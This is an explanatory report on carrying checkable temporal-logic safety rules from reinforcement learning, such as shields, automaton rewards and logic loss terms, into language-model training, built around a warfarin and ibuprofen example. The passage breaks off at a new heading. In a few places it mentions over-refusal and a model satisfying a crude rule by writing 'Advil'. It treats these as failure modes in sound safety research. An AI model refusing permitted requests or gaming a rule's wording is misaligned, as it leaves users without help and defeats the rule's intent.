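# Combining logic-based safety constraints from reinforcement learning with the instruction tuning of language models

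## The question and the ideas it rests on

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent tries actions, receives rewards and changes its behaviour to earn more of them. Developers of chat assistants combine the two, and they keep their assistants from doing harm mostly through examples of good answers and people's judgements of which answers are better. Researchers in reinforcement learning also use a stricter method. They write a safety rule, called a safety specification, in a formal language so that a program can check whether given behaviour satisfies it, and then they block or penalise actions that break it. On small control problems, where a program can read the situation directly, researchers can sometimes prove that the agent will never break the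 rule.

The question is whether developers can use logic-based safety constraints from reinforcement learning (rules that a program can check) to train a model that writes free text. If they can, would the model's answers be safer and at least as accurate?

The clause about accuracy is needed because a model could obey every prohibition by declining every request. Training for one goal can also damage the other. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) describes how further training for a particular task often weakens a model's safety behaviour, even when the training data look harmless. It also argues that this damage is avoidable when the reward comes from a program that verifies the answers, and proves this for cases where the reward is statistically independent of safety. That condition is hard to meet, since a reward for useful advice about pain, for example, is unlikely to be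 independent of a rule about dangerous painkillers.

### Training a language model

Training starts with pretraining, which adjusts the model's parameters to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text, mostly from the web. The pretrained model does little besides continue text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) compares how two models responded to the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pretrained model from Meta, named George W. Bush and then continued with text about senators, executive orders and a convention on plant varieties. Tülu 3 405B, made by training that model further, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped.

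Instruction tuning is the first part of that further training. The model continues to train on predicting the next token, but now only on instructions paired with good answers. InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model whose recipe became standard, used about 10,000 such examples, and Tülu 3 used about a million.

Next comes reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People compare answers to the same prompt, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer people prefer. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. In symbols, training maximises

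E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where x is the prompt, y the answer and r the reward model's score. E stands for the average over many prompts and answers. KL measures how far the model's probabilities π have moved from those of the starting model, π_ref, and the number β sets how heavily that distance counts. The second term matters for accuracy, since it holds the model close to a version that already knew a good deal.

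Preference optimisation trains directly on pairs of better and worse answers, without a reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), published in May 2023, is the best-known method, and ORPO is a later one. Like RLHF, these methods use comparisons, which can teach a prohibition by marking answers to avoid, whereas instruction tuning only gives the model answers to imitate.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards already uses programs to check language models' answers during training. The reward depends on whether an answer is correct, for instance whether a sum is right. These programs mostly check correctness, though, and safety is harder to define as a set of right answers.

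### Writing an answer as a series of actions

Reinforcement learning describes its problems as Markov decision processes. Such a process has a set of states S, a set of actions A, probabilities P for the state that follows each action, a reward function r, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The agent's policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. Lambert's simplest example is a thermostat, and a language model fits the same scheme:

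| Part | Thermostat | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| State | The room temperature | The conversation and the answer so far |
| Action | Heater on or off | The next token |
| Transition | The room warms or cools | The new token joins the text |
| Reward | 1 within two degrees of the target, otherwise 0 | The reward model's score for the finished answer |
| Policy | The rule for switching the heater | The probabilities of possible next tokens |

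In practice, RLHF usually simplifies this by treating the whole answer as one action, with one score and no discount, as Lambert explains. That score covers several hundred tokens and does not identify which sentence did the harm. The size of a step depends on the purpose. A filter that works during writing has to follow single tokens, while a rule about what a user said earlier has to follow the turns of a conversation.

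Safety enters through a second number. A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost function c, which charges for harm separately from reward, and a limit d. Let R be the total reward over an episode and C the total cost. The task is then to

maximise E[R] subject to E[C] ≤ d.

*Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this form for episodes of fixed length and calls a policy feasible when its expected cost stays within the limit. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) allows several costs at once, each with its own limit, so a designer could cap dangerous medical advice and leaks of private data separately.

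The limit applies to an average. Suppose C is 1 if a conversation contains dangerous advice and 0 otherwise. Then E[C] is the probability of dangerous advice, and setting d = 0.01 allows it in one out of a hundred conversations. Only d = 0 bans it, and no finite number of trial conversations can confirm that the probability is exactly zero.

A fixed penalty subtracted from the reward can be too small to prevent harm. Suppose people like definite recommendations, so a dangerous but confident answer scores 3 points higher than a careful one. If the penalty for danger is 2 points, training will favour the dangerous answer. Under a constraint, the designer sets how much harm is tolerable, and the training procedure has to find the penalty weight that keeps harm within that limit. Safe RLHF applies this approach to language models, using a separate cost model trained to score harm.

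### The warfarin rule

Warfarin is a drug that slows blood clotting, and ibuprofen, a common painkiller, raises the risk of serious bleeding in people who take warfarin. A sensible rule for an assistant is therefore that once a user has said they take warfarin, no answer may recommend ibuprofen.

The rule concerns the order of events, and temporal logic exists for such rules. It extends ordinary logic with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". In its best-known form, linear temporal logic (LTL), the rule is

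G(w → G ¬i)

with these symbols:

- w is true at a turn if the user says in it that they take warfarin. A turn is one message from the user together with the answer to it.
- i is true at a turn if the answer recommends ibuprofen. Both w and i are atomic propositions, the basic true-or-false statements from which a specification is built.
- ¬ means "not".
- → means "if … then". The whole is false only when the left side is true and the right side false.
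- G means "always" (from "globally"): what follows it holds at this turn and at every later one.

From the inside outwards, G ¬i means that no answer recommends ibuprofen from now on. The arrow makes this depend on w, and the outer G applies the whole condition at every turn, since the user may mention warfarin at any point. A short conversation shows the effect:

| Turn | What happens | w | i |
|---|---|---|---|
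| 1 | The user has a headache; the answer recommends ibuprofen | false | true |
| 2 | The user mentions taking warfarin and asks about diet; the answer covers diet | true | false |
| 3 | The user asks about a sore knee; the answer recommends an ice pack | false | false |
| 4 | The user asks for something stronger; the answer recommends ibuprofen | false | true |

Turn 1 does not break the rule, because nobody had mentioned warfarin yet. A careful assistant would correct that advice at turn 2, but this formula does not require it. Turn 4 breaks the rule even though the user does not mention warfarin again there, because the inner G keeps the ban on ibuprofen in force in later turns. Without the inner G, the formula would be G(w → ¬i), which forbids ibuprofen only in the turn where the user mentions warfarin, and the conversation would pass.

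LTLf, the version of LTL for finite sequences, is the natural choice here because conversations end and the original LTL describes infinite sequences.

The truth values of w and i are inputs to the formula. Somebody or something must still decide that a user who writes "my doctor put me on Coumadin" has mentioned warfarin, which Coumadin contains, and that an answer warning against ibuprofen does not recommend it. Deciding from the text whether a proposition is true or false is called grounding. A checker is a program that grounds the propositions and then evaluates the formula. A language model has no equivalent of the sensor that does almost all of a thermostat's grounding.

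The rule also does not penalize excessive caution, so an assistant that stopped discussing pain with anyone would satisfy it. Declining a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one is called over-refusal, and a fair test has to count over-refusals as well as breaches.

### Where logic can enter

Neurosymbolic AI combines neural networks with explicit symbols and rules. Yang, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence*, survey its contributions to the reasoning of language models. They divide model-building into data construction, fine-tuning and inference, and the warfarin rule could act at any of these three stages.

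A logic-based safety rule could act on the training data. A checker can remove instruction-tuning examples that break the rule, or mark the rule-breaking answer in each pair as the worse one. In reasoning research, logic solvers also generate the training examples. Researchers built LogiPT, for instance, by training a language model to imitate a solver's recorded deductions. This approach is harder to use for safety because a solver can produce correct deductions but not tactful advice about a sore knee.

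The checker could also act through the reward or the constraint. The model writes an answer, the checker evaluates it, and the result changes the reward or counts as a cost. Yang and colleagues list several systems that learn from this kind of symbolic feedback. Most are for mathematics, planning or code, and one, OpenAI's rule-based rewards, is for safety.

The constraint could also act after training, during generation. A program could check the text as the model writes it and block any continuation that would break the rule, or it could reject a finished answer and have the model generate another. The counterpart in reinforcement learning is the shield, which blocks or changes forbidden actions.

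The strength of the guarantee depends on where the constraint is applied. Training data and rewards change probabilities, so a forbidden answer becomes rarer but remains possible. Only a check during generation can exclude it, and only to the extent that the grounding is right. Checking every answer also takes computing time for as long as the model is in use, whereas the computation for training is done before release.

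### Three meanings of "logic-based"

Authors use "logic-based", "rule-based" and "specification" for methods that offer very different assurances.

In the strictest sense, the specification is a formula such as G(w → G ¬i), a program evaluates it, and a proof shows that the system cannot break it under stated assumptions.

In a looser sense, logic-based constraints also include explicit rules that a language model checks. Developers write separate, precise statements, such as "the answer recommends a drug that interacts with one the user takes", and the model decides whether each is true of an answer. A formula may combine these decisions exactly, but any of them can be wrong, so the result doesn't prove that the text follows the rules.

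In the loosest sense, the developers write principles in ordinary language and give them to the model as text, either in its instructions or during the creation of its training data. The model then interprets the words to decide what they require. This approach is attractive because a single principle, such as "Do not give advice that could endanger the user's health", covers the warfarin case and thousands of others that nobody has formalised. However, no program can directly check whether the model complies with it.

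Mathematical notation can obscure which sense a paper uses. *Internalizing Safety Understanding in Large Reasoning Models via Verification* (2026) defines a set of safety specifications and a verification function that returns 1 for a safe answer and 0 for an unsafe one. The specifications are "principles that govern AI behavior", and the definition leaves open how to compute the function, even though the notation suggests the strict sense.

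### A proposal from 2023 and the field's view in 2026

In *Building Trustworthy NeuroSymbolic AI Systems*, Gaur and Sheth (2023) made an early proposal to put explicit rules into the instruction tuning of language models. They thought the safety rules of that time were too loose, citing the 16 they counted in Anthropic's assistant Claude and the 23 in DeepMind's Sparrow. They also found compliance fragile. They gave GPT-3.5 Turbo one instruction about honest communication, then asked it rephrased versions of a question from a man who feared he was a bad boyfriend. In six of 20 trials, the model gave an undesirable answer, such as confirming the fear. The test used one question and a small sample, so it gives little evidence of how often such failures happen in general.

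As a remedy, they proposed taking the rules from clinical practice. PHQ-9 is a nine-question form that doctors use to screen for depression, and GAD-7 is a similar form for anxiety. A model tuned on such forms would ask the established questions before offering advice. An evaluator with access to medical knowledge would reward text that matched the relevant concepts and penalize text that did not. In a preliminary test on posts about depression, a combination of two models with this added knowledge beat GPT-3.5 by 6% at judging which PHQ-9 questions a post answers. It also beat GPT-3.5 by 21% on BLEURT, a measure of how closely its questions resembled those on the form.

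Neither figure measures harm avoided, and GPT-3.5 was only prompted, while the model it was compared with was specially prepared. The clinical forms are also not a specification with a proof. Gaur and Sheth expected grounded rules to let models avoid the trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness, but a reward works by trading one goal against another.

In a follow-up, *Neurosymbolic AI for Enhancing Instructability in Generative AI*, Sheth, Pallagani and Roy (2024) moved much of the logic outside the model. They argued that instruction tuning teaches surface patterns and works poorly for rare tasks. They proposed a symbolic planner that splits an instruction into subtasks, a parser that turns these into concrete actions, and an executor that carries them out while keeping track of the state. In their example of a tour of Japan, the parser secures tickets for Kyoto's Gion festival on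 4 April, but the festival takes place in July, which shows that a well-organized plan can still contain factual errors.

By 2026 researchers in the field were putting that problem first. In *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026) wrote up discussions at a workshop of the French research agency CNRS. The paper is a position statement by people committed to the approach and reports no new experiments. They see safety as one of the most promising uses of neurosymbolic AI, and they distinguish encouraging compliance through rewards and penalties from enforcing it, which requires an explicit check on the system's output.

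Their main worry is that the neural network may not interpret the symbols in the rule as the person who wrote it intended. They cite a driving system that has to stop for red lights and for pedestrians. It may learn to represent pedestrians as red lights, since both call for the same action. Nobody would notice the mistake until the same concepts were used to steer an emergency vehicle, which may pass a red light but must still stop for a pedestrian. Similarly, a language model could satisfy a crude version of the warfarin rule by never writing "ibuprofen" but still recommending Advil, a brand of the same drug.

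Marra and colleagues also reject three common objections. One is that the symbolic part must be differentiable, meaning that small changes in its input produce small, measurable changes in its output, as training a neural network usually requires. They reply that only the neural part needs this, so a checker that returns only yes or no can still guide training. Another objection is that the method must treat its symbols as statistically independent. Some models do so by choice, while others represent the dependence directly.

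They concede more to the third objection, that the approach cannot scale. Exact probabilistic reasoning over logical rules can become intractable, and compiling the rules in advance can produce structures of exponential size. They answer with approximations and an example from protein design, where training handled several thousand interacting amino acids. But an amino acid is a ready-made symbol from a short, fixed alphabet, and free text has no equivalent. For the warfarin rule, the logic takes almost no computation, since a program only has to remember whether w has been true yet. Nearly all the difficulty is in deciding whether w and i are true from what people and models write.

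## How logic constrains a reinforcement-learning policy

If a program could tell at every turn whether the user has mentioned warfarin and whether the answer recommends ibuprofen, it could be used to make the policy follow a rule against that combination. The program could remove forbidden actions before the agent chooses, make risky actions less likely, reward the agent for obeying the rule, or add a penalty to the loss, the number that training tries to minimize. Researchers have built all four methods, though mostly for grid worlds, cars and video games in which the agent has only a few actions.

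### Shielding

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) showed how to compute a shield from a temporal-logic rule in four steps, before training starts.

The program begins by translating the rule into an automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states that reads the truth values of the propositions turn by turn. The warfarin rule needs three states, and the table gives the next state for each combination of w (warfarin mentioned) and i (ibuprofen recommended):

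| Current state | neither | only i | only w | both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Disclosed | Violated |
| Disclosed | Disclosed | Violated | Disclosed | Violated |
| Violated | Violated | Violated | Violated | Violated |

In the four-turn conversation about the headache and the sore knee, the automaton stays in "not disclosed" after turn 1, moves to "disclosed" at turn 2, stays there at turn 3 and reaches "violated" at turn 4.

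Once a conversation reaches the "violated" state, no later turn can take it out of that state. Shields only work for rules of this kind, where any breach is permanent and can be detected after a finite number of steps. They don't work for a rule like "The assistant must eventually answer the question", because in a conversation without a fixed end the answer could always come later.

Next, the designer supplies an abstraction, a coarse model of the environment with finitely many states. It may include events that never happen, but it must not leave out any that do. For the warfarin rule, a model in which the user may or may not mention warfarin at any turn is sufficient.

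The program then combines the automaton and the abstraction into a game between the environment and the agent. At each step the environment chooses what happens and the agent responds with an action. The agent loses if the automaton ever reaches "violated". The program solves the game backwards. It marks the violated states as lost, then keeps marking states in which the environment has a move that leaves the agent no way to avoid a lost state, until it finds no more. The remaining states form the winning region W.

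Finally, the shield permits an action only if the action leads to a state in W.

The game is trivial for the warfarin rule because the assistant can always decline to recommend ibuprofen. Both unviolated states are therefore in W, and the shield removes ibuprofen recommendations from disclosure onwards. Working backwards matters when an action looks harmless now but leaves no way to avoid a violation later. Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate this with a water tank that holds 100 litres. Between 1 and 2 litres a second flow in while the valve is open, and up to 1 litre a second flows out. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. The resulting game has 602 states. The shield forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres because, at 94 litres, three seconds of inflow could add 6 more and fill the tank.

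This foresight can make the shield too restrictive. Suppose the warfarin rule instead said that no conversation may contain both a disclosure of warfarin and a recommendation of ibuprofen, in either order. If the assistant recommended ibuprofen at turn 1, the user might mention warfarin at turn 2. The model of the user allows this at any time, so the shield would have to forbid recommending ibuprofen to anyone. The designer could avoid that by assuming that a user who has denied taking warfarin never mentions it later. But people forget what they take, and the guarantee would not cover a user who denied taking warfarin and later remembered it.

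If the environment behaves as the abstraction allows, the shield guarantees that the agent never breaks the rule, either during training or afterwards. The shield also interferes as little as possible, blocking an action only when some environment consistent with the abstraction could then force a breach. If the real environment does something outside the abstraction, the construction counts the game as won from that point, and the shield offers no further protection.

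A designer can place the shield before the agent, where it supplies a list of safe actions, or after the agent, where it replaces an unsafe choice with a safe one. A shield placed after the agent works even with a policy that is already trained. If this shield is used during training, the designer can either penalize the agent for the unsafe choice or give that choice the reward for the safe action that replaced it. In both cases the agent may still choose unsafe actions after training, so the shield has to stay on.

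The experiments covered five small tasks:

| Task | Rule | Time to compute the shield | Result with the shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9×9 grid with bombs | Do not crash; do not stay on a bomb for more than two steps | 2 seconds | No penalties for unsafe moves, and faster learning |
| 15×9 grid with a moving opponent | Do not crash | 0.6 seconds | No penalties for unsafe moves, and faster learning |
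| Car driving round a block | Do not hit a wall | 2 seconds | No crashes; the unshielded car still crashed at the end of training |
| *Seaquest*, an Atari submarine game | Surface before oxygen runs out, but not early without rescued divers | Not reported | No breaches, and about the same score |
| Water tank | Do not overflow or run dry; keep each valve setting for three seconds | Under 1 second | The best policy in less time |

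None of the shielded agents performed worse than the unshielded ones. In the smaller grid, an unshielded agent heavily penalized for unsafe moves never reached the top score, but the shielded agent did. This suggests that blocking an action can reduce performance less than punishing it, at least when the shield has an accurate model.

These agents also had very reliable information about safety. In both grids, the abstraction described the environment exactly. In *Seaquest*, the agent learned from images of the screen, but the shield received the depth, oxygen level and number of divers directly from the simulator. The main drawback Alshiekh and colleagues acknowledge is that someone has to supply an approximate model of when each action is unsafe.

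### Probabilistic logic shields

A conventional shield treats each action as either safe or unsafe, which is awkward when the program is only 80% sure that there is an obstacle ahead. Yang, Marra and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields*, replaced this yes-or-no decision with a probability. Their shield turns the agent's policy π into a safer policy π⁺:

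π⁺(a|s) = P(safe|s, a) · π(a|s) / P_π(safe|s)

Here P(safe|s, a) is the probability that action a is safe in state s. The denominator P_π(safe|s) is the average of this probability over all actions, weighted by how likely the original policy is to choose each one. Dividing by it makes the new probabilities sum to 1.

The safety probabilities come from a logic program whose basic facts can be uncertain. In one example from the paper, a car's sensors report an obstacle ahead with probability 0.8, and a rule in the program gives a 0.9 chance of a crash if the car accelerates towards an obstacle. Accelerating leads to a crash with probability 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, so it is safe with probability 0.28. A neural network can estimate the probability of the obstacle from an image, while the rule about crashing remains written explicitly in the program.

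For a made-up example with the assistant, suppose a user who probably takes warfarin asks about a sore knee, and the model is choosing among three answers:

| Answer | π | P(safe) | Product | π⁺ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommend ibuprofen | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| Recommend another painkiller | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.27 | 0.63 |
| Recommend an ice pack | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.23 |

The products add up to 0.43, which is the average safety of the original policy. Dividing each product by 0.43 gives the last column. The average safety of the new policy is 0.14 × 0.1 + 0.63 × 0.9 + 0.23 × 1.0, or about 0.81.

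The shielded policy is always at least as safe as the original, according to the same safety estimates. If p is the safety of an action and E is the average under the original policy π, then the original policy's safety is E[p] and the shielded policy's safety is E[p²] / E[p]. Variance cannot be negative, so E[p²] is at least E[p]², and the ratio is at least E[p].

However, the improvement can be small. If the model had started with a probability of 0.98 for ibuprofen and 0.01 for each of the other answers, the same calculation would leave ibuprofen at about 0.84. The shield reweights the policy's existing probabilities, so a dangerous action that starts with a high probability keeps most of it unless the action's safety is close to zero.

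This is one reason to train the policy through the shield. Policy-gradient training, the usual method for neural networks in reinforcement learning, makes rewarded actions more likely by following the gradient, which measures how a small change in each parameter would change the logarithm of an action's probability. For the shielded policy this logarithm is

log π⁺(a|s) = log P(safe|s, a) + log π(a|s) − log P_π(safe|s).

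Every term changes smoothly with the network's output, and software compiles the logic program into a circuit of additions and multiplications, so the gradient passes through the shield to the network. The last term sums over every available action, so training accounts for the danger of actions the agent did not try.

A shield that only rejects actions provides no such gradient. The usual workaround is to update the original policy as if it had chosen the accepted action by itself, although the policy and the shield chose it together. Yang and colleagues point out that this mismatch can produce a worse policy even when the safety information is perfect. In that case, they prove that their method converges to an optimal policy.

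When information is uncertain, the shield still allows some unsafe actions, and a high reward can reinforce them. The method therefore adds a safety loss, −log P_π⁺(safe|s), which is zero only when the shielded policy is safe with probability 1. A weight α scales this loss.

The researchers tested the method on two grid games and a car-racing game, training each agent for 600,000 steps with five random seeds. With sensors that were more than 99% accurate, the method had 51.3% fewer breaches than unshielded PPO, a standard policy-gradient algorithm, and 24.5% fewer than a shield that rejected actions outright. Its average return, the total reward per episode, was 4.5% higher than PPO's and 6.5% higher than the rejecting shield's. The best values of α were generally between 0.1 and 1.

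In car racing, the rejecting shield led to 18% more breaches than using no shield, even with perfect sensors. The sensors detected grass beside the track but not the car's momentum. The shield's propositions therefore lacked information it needed, and it allowed actions that carried the car off the road.

Looking further ahead reduced breaches but quickly became expensive. Yang and colleagues measured the cost in their version of *Pac-Man*:

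| Steps ahead | Sensors | Circuit size | Evaluation time (seconds) | Return | Breaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 116 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 12 | 1,073 | 0.08 | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 24 | 8,246 | 0.66 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 40 | 373,676 | 27.39 | Not reported | Not reported |

Return and breaches are normalised. Looking three steps ahead instead of one cut breaches by about 30%, but adding a fourth step made the circuit 45 times larger. This kind of look-ahead is infeasible for a language model if each token counts as a step, because the model may write a hundred tokens between the start of a sentence and the point where it becomes dangerous.

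### Shielding several steps at once

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) avoids the growing circuit by shielding whole sequences of actions, called options. In the experiments, an option was "drive to the next junction in this direction". The rough equivalent for a language model would be a sentence or a complete answer.

An option is safe only if all its steps are safe, so its safety is the product of its steps' safety probabilities, averaged over the ways the option could unfold. Small risks therefore add up. An option with ten steps that are each 99% safe is about 90% safe, and one with 200 steps that are each 99.9% safe is only 82% safe.

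Computing this average exactly would again require a model of the environment. The method instead trains a critic, a table or neural network that estimates an option's safety from experience. After each step, training moves the critic's estimate towards the safety of that step multiplied by the critic's estimate for the rest of the option, or by 1 if the option has just ended. Ascari and colleagues prove that the exact form of this calculation has a single solution if every option ends within a fixed number of steps. The shield then reweights options with the same formula Yang and colleagues used for single actions.

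The tests took place in LogiCity, a simulated town where the agent had to reach a goal without entering a military zone or driving into pedestrians near a school. On the larger map, a critic trained alongside the policy reduced breaches by 87% compared with an unshielded agent using the same options, and by 83% compared with one trained with a Lagrange multiplier, a penalty weight that rises while the agent exceeds its safety limit. An agent with a shield on single steps also had few breaches on this map, but it never learned to reach the goal.

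On a smaller map, the car repeated its previous move with probability 0.3 to imitate momentum. All the methods reached the goal there, so the comparison is fairer. Shielding options led to 75% fewer breaches than shielding single steps when the critic learned during training, and 98% fewer when the researchers had trained the critic beforehand.

The results seem encouraging for text, where meaning also builds up over many small steps. But the researchers supplied the options and assumed that the rules were correct and the sensors were free of noise. A critic also gives only an estimate, so the shield cannot prove that an option is safe.

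### Rewards generated by an automaton

The automaton can also produce the reward. *Certified Reinforcement Learning with Logic Guidance* (Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening, 2019) applies this approach to any rule in linear temporal logic, including rules about what the agent must eventually achieve.

The method translates the rule into an automaton for infinite sequences, with certain sets of states marked as accepting. A run satisfies the rule if it visits every accepting set infinitely often. For example, the rule "visit the charging station and the warehouse repeatedly" would have one accepting set for each place.

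A labelling function lists the propositions that are true in each state of the environment. After every action, the program reads these labels and moves the automaton to its next state. The agent chooses its next action based on the pair (s, q), where s is the state of the environment and q is the state of the automaton. The agent needs q as memory because the right action may depend on whether a disclosure happened ten steps ago. The program only has to store the current q, so it never builds the full set of pairs in advance.

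The reward depends on a list of accepting sets that the agent has yet to visit:

- If the automaton enters a set on the list, the agent receives a positive reward and the program removes that set.
- If the automaton enters no set on the list, the reward is zero or close to it.
- Once the agent has visited all the sets, the program restores the list, so the agent has to visit them again to keep earning rewards.

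Hasanbeig and colleagues prove that, in environments with finitely many states and with a suitable discount factor, the policy that earns the most reward is also the most likely to satisfy the rule. If no policy can satisfy it, the method finds one that reaches as many accepting sets as possible. The program can also calculate the probability of satisfaction while the agent learns, which is the "certificate" in the paper's title. For continuous environments, they use a neural network and offer only experimental evidence.

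The certificate may be a weak guarantee, because the paper counts a policy as satisfying a rule if the probability of doing so is above zero, and the best available probability could still be low. The proof also assumes that the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often, including the forbidden ones. This would be unacceptable for a robot learning among people, but it matters less for a language model because nobody has to act on the answers it writes during training.

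A bigger problem for an assistant is that this reward covers only what the formula mentions. An assistant that sent only empty messages would earn the full reward under the warfarin rule. The designer could add "eventually answer the question" to the formula, but then a program would have to decide what counts as an answer. Adding a separate reward for helpfulness is easier, though the policy with the highest total reward might no longer be the one most likely to obey the rule.

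### A logic term in the training loss

The method closest to instruction tuning adds the rule to the loss of a model that predicts sequences. *Neuro-Symbolic Injection of LTLf Constraints in Autoregressive Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Ansarifard, Mancanelli and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models. An autoregressive policy produces a sequence one item at a time, each depending on those before it. The paper's main test case, the Trajectory Transformer, represents an agent's states, actions and rewards as tokens and learns to predict the next one. It learns from a fixed set of recorded episodes, much as instruction tuning uses a fixed set of answers.

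The training loss is

L = α · L_φ + (1 − α) · L_D.

L_D is the loss for predicting the next token in the recorded data, and has the same form as the loss in instruction tuning. The logic loss, L_φ = −log P̂, penalises sequences that break the rule φ, where P̂ is the estimated probability that a sequence written by the model satisfies the rule. α sets the balance between L_D and L_φ.

An exact value for this probability would require going through every possible sequence, so the method estimates it from samples in three steps.

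The model generates several complete sequences. Ordinary sampling would pick a single token at each position, and that discrete choice would block the gradient. The method therefore uses Gumbel-Softmax sampling, which adds random noise to the model's token scores and produces a blend that is almost entirely one token but still varies smoothly with those scores.

DeepDFA, a differentiable version of the automaton, then reads these blends. It keeps a probability for each state instead of being in exactly one. In the warfarin example, suppose it gives "not disclosed" a probability of 0.2 and "disclosed" 0.8. If the user says nothing new about warfarin and the next answer recommends ibuprofen with probability 0.1, the probability of "violated" becomes 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08.

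If the conversation ended there, the sequence would satisfy the rule with probability 0.92. The method averages this probability over all samples to get P̂, and training then changes the parameters to raise P̂. In the example, training would make the ibuprofen recommendation less likely.

The experiments used a grid containing bombs, walls and goals. One rule was to avoid bombs, G(¬bomb). The other also required reaching a goal, G(¬bomb) ∧ F(goal), where ∧ means "and" and F means "eventually". For the Trajectory Transformer, the results at the best value of α were:

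| Rule | α | Satisfied the rule | Reached a goal | Hit a bomb | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid bombs | 0 | 0.353 | 0.018 | 0.647 | −0.929 |
| Avoid bombs | 0.8 | 0.499 | 0.027 | 0.470 | −0.792 |
| Avoid bombs and reach a goal | 0 | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0.647 | −0.929 |
| Avoid bombs and reach a goal | 0.1 | 0.047 | 0.047 | 0.650 | −0.903 |

The logic term raised compliance with the simple rule from 35% to 50% without lowering the return. Even so, the agent hit a bomb in 47% of episodes and reached a goal in fewer than 3%. In most of the episodes that counted as safe, the agent avoided the bombs without reaching a goal.

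The result for the combined rule was weaker. Compliance rose from 1.8% to 4.7%, a large relative gain, but the agent still failed in 95% of episodes and hit bombs slightly more often than before. The results also depended heavily on the weight α, which worked best at 0.8 for the simple rule and 0.1 for the combined rule.

Ansarifard and colleagues also tried the Decision Transformer, which predicts only actions. The logic term seemed to work perfectly here, but the details differ between two versions of the paper. In the earlier version, weights up to 0.4 made no difference, and a weight of 0.8 led to full compliance with both rules. In the version published in July 2026, they report that every weight they tried eliminated bomb hits under the simple rule, and that the best results came at 0.4 for the simple rule and 0.9 for the combined one. The published version mentions three random seeds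 in one place and "both seeds" in another. With so few runs, and with such variation in which weights worked, full compliance on one small grid is weak evidence that the method works in general.

The Decision Transformer does not predict states, so it also needed a separate model of how the environment responds to actions. Similarly, a language model writes only its own half of a conversation, so applying a rule to later turns would require simulated users.

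The method is also harder to apply to text than to the grid, where a simple lookup shows whether a position contains a bomb, so the automaton can read the model's tokens almost directly. Ansarifard and colleagues note that existing methods for text likewise tend to assume that the formula refers directly to the generated tokens. That would work for banning the word "ibuprofen", but whether a sentence recommends ibuprofen depends on the whole sentence. For the gradient to reach the language model, the program that classifies the sentence would itself have to be differentiable and able to take blends of tokens as input.

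### What the guarantees assume and what changes for text

The proofs behind these methods do not all need the same assumptions, but between them they rely on four:

| Assumption | In the experiments | For a chat assistant |
|---|---|---|
| A model of the environment | Limits on the flow of water into a tank | Exact for the next token, very rough for the next user message |
| A finite abstraction | A game with 602 states | A few automaton states, if the propositions cover everything relevant |
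| A small set of actions | Four or five moves, or eight headings | About 100,000 tokens, or vastly more complete answers |
| Known labels | A simulator or sensor reports a wall or a bomb | A program has to interpret what people and models write |

The need for an environment model is not a major obstacle to enforcing the warfarin rule. Within a single answer, the environment is perfectly predictable because each token the model chooses is added to the text. Between answers, the user can write anything, but enforcing the rule doesn't require predicting their message because a safe answer is always available. A rule about consequences, such as one guaranteeing that no answer ever leads someone to take a dangerous dose, would be much harder to enforce because the designer would need a model of what people do after reading the advice.

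The action space is a more serious problem. If each token is an action, the policy has about 100,000 choices at every step. A computer can manage that many, but a single token is rarely safe or unsafe on its own. The shield would have to allow or block the word "ibuprofen" before the model has generated the rest of the sentence, which could be "ibuprofen will help" or "ibuprofen is dangerous for you".

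Treating the whole answer as one action solves that problem, since a complete answer either recommends ibuprofen or does not. But with 100,000 possible tokens at each of 200 positions, there are 100,000²⁰⁰ = 10¹⁰⁰⁰ possible answers, so no program can list the safe ones or add up their probabilities to calculate P_π(safe|s). Sampling gives an estimate, but it is unreliable for rare failures. If one answer in 10,000 breaks the rule, a sample of 100 answers has about a 99% chance of containing no breach.

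An automaton over propositions makes it unnecessary to list the answers. It reads only w and i, which have four possible combinations, so the warfarin rule fits in a table with three rows. The automaton distinguishes only two groups among the 10¹⁰⁰⁰ answers, those that recommend ibuprofen and those that do not. Larger sets of rules can still require a lot of computation, since each new proposition doubles the number of combinations and a long formula can produce a very large automaton. The number of combinations and the size of the automaton depend on the rules and do not grow with the length of the answers.

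Grounding still has to label each answer correctly. The proofs take the labels as given, so they guarantee only that the sequence of labels obeys the rule. If a label is wrong, the answer can still break the rule.

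## Writing a safety rule that a program can check against text

Shields and automaton-based rewards need labels such as w (the user takes warfarin) and i (the answer recommends ibuprofen) as input. For a conversation, a developer first has to build a checker that produces these labels from the text.

Writing a safety rule that a program can check against text takes five steps. The developer chooses the rule, splits it into atomic propositions, translates it into a logical formula, builds a classifier (a program that reads text and returns true or false) for each proposition, and has a program evaluate the formula on the classifiers' outputs.

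### Splitting the rule

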